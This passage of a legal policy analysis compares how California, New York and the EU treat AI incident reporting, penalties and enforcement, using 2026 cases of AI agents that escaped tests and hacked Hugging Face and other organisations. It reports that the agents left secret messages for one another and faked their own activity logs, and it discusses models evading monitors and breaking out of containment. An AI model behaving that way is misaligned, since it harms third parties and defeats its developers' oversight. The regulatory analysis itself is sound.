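|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | German wiki, May | Reuters, 4 September |
| OpenAI | RubyGems, May | Independent researchers, 11 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Google | Three companies | Google, 18 September |

Companies currently decide what, when and how to report after such incidents, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). All three laws have reporting rules meant to limit that discretion.

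### California's definition and its exception for evaluations

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth kind could apply.

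That category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside any test that the developer set up to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially grown. A developer has to report only if all of these conditions are met.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's emergency services office, told the hearing on 10 August that the case "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't show which condition the hack failed to meet.

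Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through the conditions one at a time in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A model that simply uses every available means to solve a task is not obviously deceiving anyone.

The evidence of deception is stronger now than when Snow spoke. More than two weeks later, in late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on comes close to the ordinary meaning of using deception to subvert monitoring.

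The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have excused OpenAI either. SB 53 exempts a test "designed to elicit this behavior", such as one in which researchers give a model a reason to lie to its monitors and see whether it does. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation, but the exception is narrower than that. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident arguably fell outside it, since nothing suggests that OpenAI designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.

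The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the Hugging Face hack far short of the mass casualties or enormous damage that SB 53 describes. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk also mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape control, and this incident involved both. A state official could therefore have argued that the hack showed a greater risk of something worse. However, the statute requires a "materially increased" risk, and a developer deciding whether to report has good reason to interpret those words strictly.

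Arnold and Llerena object that a developer only has to report after concluding that its model deceived it or has become more dangerous, even though officials need the report to find out whether either happened. They would require developers to report loss of control and theft of a model even when nobody is harmed.

### What a California report would have contained

Even for a reportable incident, SB 53 requires only a short report. According to the section of the law on Counsel Stack, the developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to say how secure the test environment was, how long it took to notice the problem or whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI's voluntary public account contained more information than the law would have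 required it to report to the state.

The usual deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. From 1 January 2027, it must publish an annual anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If officials continue to interpret the definition as Snow did, these summaries won't include incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

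### New York's shorter deadline

New York's amended RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena, and so does Illinois's SB 315. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York, according to FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. A developer covered by both laws that discovered an incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 would have to report it to New York by noon on Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March.

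But a faster deadline doesn't help if the event doesn't meet the definition of an incident. A repeat of the Hugging Face hack in 2027 would raise the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk in New York as in California.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements without another statute. Arnold and Llerena consider this kind of rulemaking power essential because officials will only learn which events matter as they occur. The office might, for instance, require reports of containment failures that harm nobody. A developer could object that the legislature chose a narrower definition and that the office can't widen it by regulation.

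### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU's definition also looks mainly to harm. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
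- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU list is easier to satisfy than California's. In California, a single death or injury counts only if it results from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or from loss of control of the model. The EU list covers a death or serious harm to health that any malfunction causes, even indirectly, and has no equivalent of SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage. But it does not cover a containment failure that harms nobody.

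Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice gives its signatories a set number of days to report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
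| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company has to update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The row on cybersecurity breaches is the most relevant to the Hugging Face hack. Article 3(49) has no separate entry for such breaches, so under the Act alone, officials would have to show, for example, that the hack seriously harmed property or exposed personal data in breach of EU privacy law. Under the Code, OpenAI had agreed to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI could argue that the row covers only breaches that also meet the Act's definition, but the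 row would then add very little.

### What OpenAI reported to Brussels

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents of the same kind.

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. Soares says the AI Act required one. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, and its caution seems right. Four days without new registrations harmed RubyGems, but that harm would be hard to call irreversible, and OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit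 any security flaws.

Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) also cites Regnier as saying that the Commission had received an incident report. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. OpenAI probably did file a report, since two outlets cite a named official, though Regnier would not say when it had arrived.

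If OpenAI did file a report, it may not have had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and agents' messages on a dormant wiki hardly amount to serious harm to property. He suggests that the Code makes it easier to file in doubtful cases because it states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. By September, OpenAI had also publicly accepted that it needed to disclose more, so insisting on a narrow definition of a serious incident would have been awkward.

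Hennis also notes that the Code, unlike the Act, mentions "near misses". A signatory does not have to report them, but it must consider them when identifying risks and reassess its safety framework if they suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. An agent escaping a test without hurting anyone would be an obvious example.

### The exclusion for research and testing

The disagreement about the EU rules concerns both how serious an incident has to be and whether the Act applies to unreleased models at all. Several provisions suggest that it does not. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. The definition of a GPAI model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the duties on GPAI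 providers should apply once their models are on the market.

Before the incidents, Pistillo (2025) examined these provisions in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. He works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Internal deployment means that a company provides a model for its own staff to use. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Pistillo concludes that testing a model before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act, but that internal deployment itself arguably falls within it, unless the company developed the model and uses it solely for scientific research.

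Pistillo argues that a model can be "on the market" without being for sale. The Act speaks of supplying a model for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and the Commission's guidelines give use in a company's internal processes as an example. Pistillo admits that this strains the natural meaning of the phrase. He is more confident in another argument. Companies usually build a model into a working system, such as a coding agent, before using it in-house. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, and Pistillo interprets Recital 97 to mean that the model inside such a system then counts as on the market too.

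The companies have a good answer in the same recital, under which the duties should not apply to a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo's argument also depends on a connection to Europe, such as employees in a Dublin office who use the system. An American developer could weaken that connection by keeping its most advanced internal model away from its European staff.

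### Duties over a model's whole lifecycle

The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk begin with the large pre-training run and last until the provider retires the model. The Code supports this, since its rule on acceptable risk covers development as well as sale. The Act's duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training begins, which would be strange if the law imposed no other duties until the model's release.

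But the lifecycle argument assumes that the Act covers the model. According to Pistillo, the duties for a covered model extend back into its development, but a model that never becomes covered brings none. A company that plans a European release therefore has duties during testing, while one that intends to keep its model in-house permanently can argue that it has none. An outsider may be unable to tell during testing which kind of model it is.

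### Released and unreleased models in the same attack

OpenAI's position is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, the exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't apply, because it covers only testing before a model is placed on the market. OpenAI had switched off Sol's safety filters, but that does not obviously make it a different model. The Code expects companies to test the versions of their models that have the fewest safeguards.

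Whether Article 55 applied to the more capable unreleased model depends largely on how OpenAI made it. If it came from the same large pre-training run as Sol or another model on sale in Europe, the Commission would treat the two as a single model already on the market, and Article 55 applied. If it came from a new run, OpenAI could invoke the exclusion, at least until it released the model in the EU or, on Pistillo's interpretation, used it internally there.

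The internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the hack, but it may be the hardest for the Commission to reach under the Act. OpenAI could rely on Article 2(8) and Article 2(6), the second of which excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo doubts that the research exclusion covers every internal model, since many are also used for ordinary commercial work.

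These distinctions matter less for incident reporting than for safeguards. A provider has to report harm that its model "directly or indirectly" led to, so a serious incident in which Sol played any real part would be reportable, whatever the status of the other models. But the Act could require OpenAI to contain its unreleased models better only if it applied to those models.

In Anthropic's case, too, coverage depends on the model. A Claude model already on sale in Europe would be covered during the test, but a prototype from a new pre-training run might not be.

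### When a model escapes from a test

In October, the Commission put forward a theory that would make some of these distinctions unnecessary. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the hack affected customers in the EU.

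Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

Scannell has the stronger argument on those words. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, either to a user or for the company's own use in the EU. OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face, and attacking that company was not their intended purpose. The exclusion also depends on when the testing takes place, not on where its effects are felt. The Commission's best answer may be the last sentence of Article 2(8), which removes testing in real-world conditions from the exclusion. Once the agents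 were attacking a real company, the test was no longer confined to a laboratory. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a way of gathering data on how a system performs outside the lab, which suggests a planned trial.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He traces this to the Act's origins as product legislation, which assumes that a manufacturer decides when its product leaves its premises. He draws a comparison with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether that excuse should be enough for an AI model, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

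The AI Office is already examining this question. In its first requests for information, it asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), so the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

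### California's summaries of risk from internal use

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with enough compute, even if it never releases the model. If it is a large developer, its framework must cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

SB 53 also has a duty aimed directly at models that the public can't use. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, unless it sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. A company that used a model in-house for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would normally have to send one or two summaries during that time.

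The EU's nearest equivalent is the model report under the Code, which must describe how the company has used the model, including any use to develop or evaluate other models. But the AI Office normally receives that report around the time of release. If the company never releases the model, California may be the only one of the two to receive regular information about it.

How much California learns depends on the company, because the duty covers summaries of "any" assessments and the Act sets no minimum standard for the assessments themselves. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind encourage companies to make risk assessments less rigorous or skip them, since a company that does no assessment has nothing to report. SB 53 partly prevents this, because a developer that promised regular assessments in its framework would break the law by skipping them, but a developer could still promise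 very little in its framework.

A summary might also not have mentioned the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI might say that an evaluation is a test of a model rather than a "use" of it. Even if the company included the hack, the state could learn of it as much as three months later, because this is a routine summary and not an incident report. The public would not see the summary, and within the Office of Emergency Services only employees with a specific need to know may have access to it.

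The state is also limited in what it can pass on. SB 53 expressly allows the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not mention sending internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions of this kind in state laws, because evidence about unreleased models is often most useful to federal agencies that deal with national security. If a summary described a model that had repeatedly tried to evade its monitors without causing a critical safety incident, California's emergency officials would have no express power under SB 53 to share it with those agencies.

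## Fines and other penalties

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. California and New York cap the penalty for each violation, so the total depends largely on how many violations a court counts. The EU can also demand that a company take a model off the European market. Neither state law gives its officials a comparable power.

### The EU ceiling

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a GPAI provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €30 million in turnover could be fined half of it. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, limits fines on small companies to the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such provision.

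To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same ceiling applies to all four grounds for a fine, including withholding documents and refusing access to a model. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for those two failures, although Christoph, writing in Lawfare in May 2026, gave one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter XII*, those figures are in Article 99 and apply to companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

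The difference matters because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to request source code, model weights and the same level of access as the provider's own employees. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine for refusing is $900 million rather than $300 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must act within five years of the end of the conduct. Each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court. A company can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

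### The state caps

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty for large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or fails to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and the Act sets no civil penalty for breaching them.

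New York also penalizes only large frontier developers, for the same four failures. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Some summaries still describe the original bill. Willkie (2025), a law firm, reported caps of $10 million and $30 million, and Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) reproduces the old wording. Morrison Foerster confirms that the amendment cut both caps by 90%. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers there had also cut SB 53's cap from $10 million to $1 million before passing it.

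The New York Law Journal (2025) called New York's stakes "modest" and reported that Governor Hochul had pressed for lower penalties. The penalty is smaller still for developers that fail to file the disclosure statement or correct false information in it. After notice and a hearing, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can charge them $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year without a statement would cost $365,000. The Attorney General could perhaps also treat the missing statement as a failure to send a required document, which carries a further penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

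### Who can bring a case

The Commission sets an EU fine itself, and a company that objects must challenge it in court. In each of the two states, the Attorney General must sue and persuade a court to impose the penalty, and private parties can't sue for it. Hugging Face, for example, could not have collected a penalty from OpenAI under SB 53, even if the hack had been a reportable incident.

As an exception, California employees who suffer retaliation for protected reports can bring their own cases, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. In the EU, companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, but the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

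Both state laws leave existing rights and remedies in place. Someone injured by a model could still sue its developer for negligence, and might use the developer's violation of its own safety framework as evidence of carelessness. Damages could far exceed $1 million, but the injured person would have to prove that the developer's conduct caused the harm. The Attorney General does not have to prove any harm to penalize a developer for violating its framework.

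### Comparing the maximum penalties

For a developer with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine is $900 million, equal to the maximum California fines for 900 violations. The gap grows with turnover because the state caps are fixed.

| Developer | Annual revenue | EU ceiling | Equivalent number of maximum California violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller company | $1 billion | $30 million | 30 |
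| Worked example | $30 billion | $900 million | 900 |
| Meta | About $200 billion (2025) | $6 billion | 6,000 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $400 billion (2025) | $12 billion | 12,000 |

At that rate, Alphabet takes in $1 million about every 80 seconds. The figures in its row hold only if the Commission would count the whole group's revenue. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention parent companies, so a small AI lab inside a large group would have good reason to dispute a fine based on group revenue. SB 53 expressly counts affiliates' revenue, but only to decide whether a developer is large.

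### How many violations?

SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. For most failures, it is fairly clear what would count as one violation: a missing document, a false statement or an unreported incident. It is much less clear when a developer doesn't follow its own framework. For example, the $30 billion developer might promise to run four safety tests on every new model, but skip all four on three models and then sell those models for 100 days.

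| What the court counts | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each skipped test | 12 | $12 million | $34 million |
| Each day | 100 | $100 million | $298 million |
| Each model on each day | 300 | $300 million | $898 million |

The New York figures assume that the developer has no earlier violations and that the $3 million cap applies from the second violation in the same case. The developer could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after a court has ruled on an earlier one. If the court agreed, New York's totals would fall to California's.

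Counting each day as a separate violation would be hard to defend in New York. The legislature wrote "for each day" into the penalty for missing disclosure statements but not into the Attorney General's penalty, which suggests that it did not intend daily counting there. California's SB 53 doesn't mention days either, but California courts have counted large numbers of violations under other laws. In a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a trial court found about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 each. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million in 2022.

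The count also determines how likely enforcement must be for the threats to be equal. A company's expected penalty is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the EU and California each imposed their maximum, the expected penalties would match when

chance in California ÷ chance in the EU = 900 ÷ number of violations

With one violation, California's expected fine would equal the EU's only if California were 900 times as likely to impose one. If the chance of an EU fine were one in 1,000, California's would have to be 90%. If the EU's chance were 1%, California's expected fine would be smaller even if enforcement there were certain. With 12 violations, California would need to be 75 times as likely to impose a fine, and with 100 violations, nine times. A court would probably count violations by model or by test, so the expected fine is much larger in the EU unless the Commission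 hardly ever imposes one.

### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if this is "necessary and appropriate". Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes this as a measure for serious cases, but the Article does not limit it to them. The Article sets a stricter test for the milder step of asking a provider to reduce a systemic risk, since the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality would make it hard to justify withdrawing a model over a minor breach.

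This is a request under the Article, but a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover. A company could in theory pay the fine and keep selling the model, although the Commission could make a new request and fine it again. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers by cutting off European customers. If the developer has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

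The July 2026 procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before opening a case, which can include keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

A provider might challenge that power in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a ban on selling a model is arguably more than a procedure. The Commission could reply that a fining procedure is of little use if the damage occurs before the procedure ends. Article 101 also does not include ignoring an interim order among its four grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to rely on the underlying breach or make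 a formal request under Article 93.

The state laws have nothing comparable. New York's original bill would have let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief", meaning a court order to do or stop something, or a ruling on what the law requires. The amended penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. SB 53 mentions injunctions only in its rules on retaliation against employees, under which an injunction stays in force during an appeal.

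State officials may still be able to get a court order through older, more general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction against unlawful business practices, and New York's Executive Law allows its Attorney General to seek one against repeated or persistent illegality in business. A court might order a developer to correct a false statement, or to stop offering a model until it has run the tests it promised in its framework. The developer would probably argue that the legislature chose only money penalties, and in New York it could cite the deleted wording. But both AI laws expressly preserve existing remedies, which favours the Attorneys General.

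### Actual fines and the cost of losing Europe

Maximum fines can be a poor guide to what companies pay. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, but Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases produced no fines in the first year. The Commission issued its first, €120 million against X, in December 2025, more than two years after the duties began to apply to the largest platforms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fines of up to 4% of turnover. Ireland's regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion under it in 2023, about 1% of the company's revenue the year before, or a little over a quarter of the maximum. A fine at the same share of the AI Act's maximum would cost the $30 billion developer about $250 million.

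Payments in California can be substantial despite the state's low caps. Its privacy law allows only a few thousand dollars per violation, yet a headline listed alongside Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports a record $12.75 million settlement with General Motors under that law. But that sum would hardly affect a company with $30 billion in revenue. The publicity from a lawsuit might do more damage, and Steptoe lists lost goodwill among the risks of breaking SB 53.

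Losing European customers could cost more than a fine. If the developer with $30 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, losing that market would cost it about $500 million a month in sales. Its lost sales would equal the maximum fine of $900 million after 55 days. The monthly figure is an upper estimate because the developer could keep selling its other models in Europe and would save the cost of running the withdrawn one. If only half of its European revenue depended on that model, its lost sales would take 110 days to equal the maximum fine.

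Withdrawing a model would also harm European businesses that had built products on it, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate. For late paperwork or an incomplete report, a fine is a more credible threat. An order to withdraw a model is more plausible if the model has a serious flaw that the developer won't fix. Blocking a new model before its European launch would disrupt fewer customers, since none would depend on it yet. The delay could still be expensive for the developer, because a frontier model may be among the best available for only a few months.

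## Enforcement in practice: the AI Office and the state attorneys general

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies. It had not fined any of them or opened a formal case. In the United States, attorneys general had sued and subpoenaed OpenAI, but mostly under general consumer protection law rather than SB 53 or any other frontier statute.

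### The Commission's three powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a GPAI provider to hand over the documents it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, along with any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if those documents aren't enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to meet its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

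If the AI Office doubted that OpenAI could contain its models during tests, it could first ask for the company's security plans and the logs of the test that led to the Hugging Face hack. If the answers left gaps, it could demand access to GPT-5.6 Sol and measure how readily the model tries to leave a closed environment. It could then ask OpenAI to build stronger test environments. At each stage, OpenAI could resist requests about its unreleased models by arguing that the Act does not cover them.

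Christoph describes the three powers as an escalating sequence, but the Commission does not always have to use them in order. For example, it can tell a provider to meet a neglected duty without evaluating the model first.

### Talks before formal demands

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it uses any of these powers, and many of its contacts with developers have been even less formal. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, calls the office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". On 31 July, two days before the powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

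Talks can produce information quickly, but a company can decline to provide it. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its newest model, while several meetings with Anthropic had not led to a similar offer. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators were still struggling at the end of July to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

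Access later improved through a different body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos months earlier. The Commission had not publicly used Article 92 to obtain this access, so voluntary access clearly works to some extent. But a company that grants access voluntarily can choose which model to share and on what terms.

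Officials also depend on companies to tell them when something has gone wrong. After the Hugging Face hack, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office has since opened two other channels, according to the European Commission: people who work with AI providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a GPAI model can report its provider. These channels are more likely than public complaints to produce evidence about a company's tests, because the public sees only the finished product.

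### Rules for examining a model

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the procedural regulation under which the Commission can request source code and model weights, took effect on 10 August 2026. It sets out how the few lines about model access in Article 92 apply in practice.

To get access to a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies what it wants and sets a deadline. It can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so that a provider can't offer a connection too slow for thousands of test questions. Testers can ask to work on the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would trace the testers' activity, because a provider that could see the test questions could train the model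 to answer them well without making it any safer.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from its own Scientific Panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or funding, and any contract with an AI provider during at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert if they give reasons.

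The rule about contracts could shrink the already small pool of groups with the skills to test these models. The Code of Practice requires companies to have outsiders test their models, so an organisation that tested a model for OpenAI in March might be a doubtful choice to test it for the Commission in October. Under the regulation, such a contract is a factor to weigh rather than an automatic bar, so the Commission may sometimes have to choose between an evaluator with recent industry ties and one with less experience of frontier models.

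The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine, but it can request information, evaluate a model and request measures without opening them. This has caused some confusion in press coverage. In October Euronews reported that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, which was true in the ordinary sense of the word, although the Commission had not opened proceedings against either company.

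Once proceedings are open, the company cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company names in advance may then read the unredacted documents, and the Commission can withhold some of these in exceptional cases. If the Commission finds no reason for a fine, it closes the case by decision. It can reopen the case if the company breaks a binding commitment or if the decision relied on misleading information. Article 101 does not clearly allow a fine for a broken commitment alone, so the power to reopen the case is a useful alternative.

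### About 40 safety staff and 60 advisers

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. At the end of July, The Next Web reported a lower figure of 36 people for the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models.

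The two figures probably describe the same unit. The lower one could come from an earlier headcount or leave out administrative staff, but nobody has explained the difference publicly. Virkkunen's number is better sourced, but she gave it when asked whether the EU had enough experts, so she had a reason to choose the higher count. By either count, a little over a quarter of the office works on frontier safety. Many of the others work on other parts of the AI Act or on the EU's programmes to promote AI.

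The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030. The AI Office's safety unit is a closer comparison than the office's total staff of 140, and it would have to grow about fourfold to reach 160. This somewhat overstates the gap, since staff outside the unit also supervise GPAI providers, for example on copyright.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP. A unit of 40 would have about three people for each developer, and they would have to read its framework and model reports, follow up on incidents and perhaps test its models. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Two months later, the Digital Omnibus gave the office more AI systems to supervise.

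The Commission is relying on outsiders to make up part of the shortfall. Its Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts on renewable two-year terms, with no more than three from any one country. The Commission says most of them work in universities. Members include Yoshua Bengio and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, who is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

The panel's outside experts can give advice and also formally press the Commission to act. If a simple majority agrees that a model may pose a systemic risk, the panel can send the AI Office an alert with its reasons, and the Commission can then question the provider, evaluate the model or request measures. The panel can also seek information if at least a third of its members approve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. But its 60 members serve in a personal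 capacity alongside their other work, so they are not a substitute for an equal number of investigators.

With so few staff, the office has to choose its priorities. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said the office should not devote all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control and neglect fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped instead that it would avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. The office's first requests covered both frontier safety and copyright.

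### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the requests fell into two groups, one on safety and security and the other mainly on copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. He infers from the requests that the office now expects providers to have worked out which tier their models are in, written the necessary documents and appointed an EU representative if they need one.

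The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, likewise reports that most requests went to companies outside the informal talks. In October, however, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Both descriptions can be true if many of the recipients were advanced developers that had had little contact with the Commission. Several Chinese companies were among those that had received requests by October.

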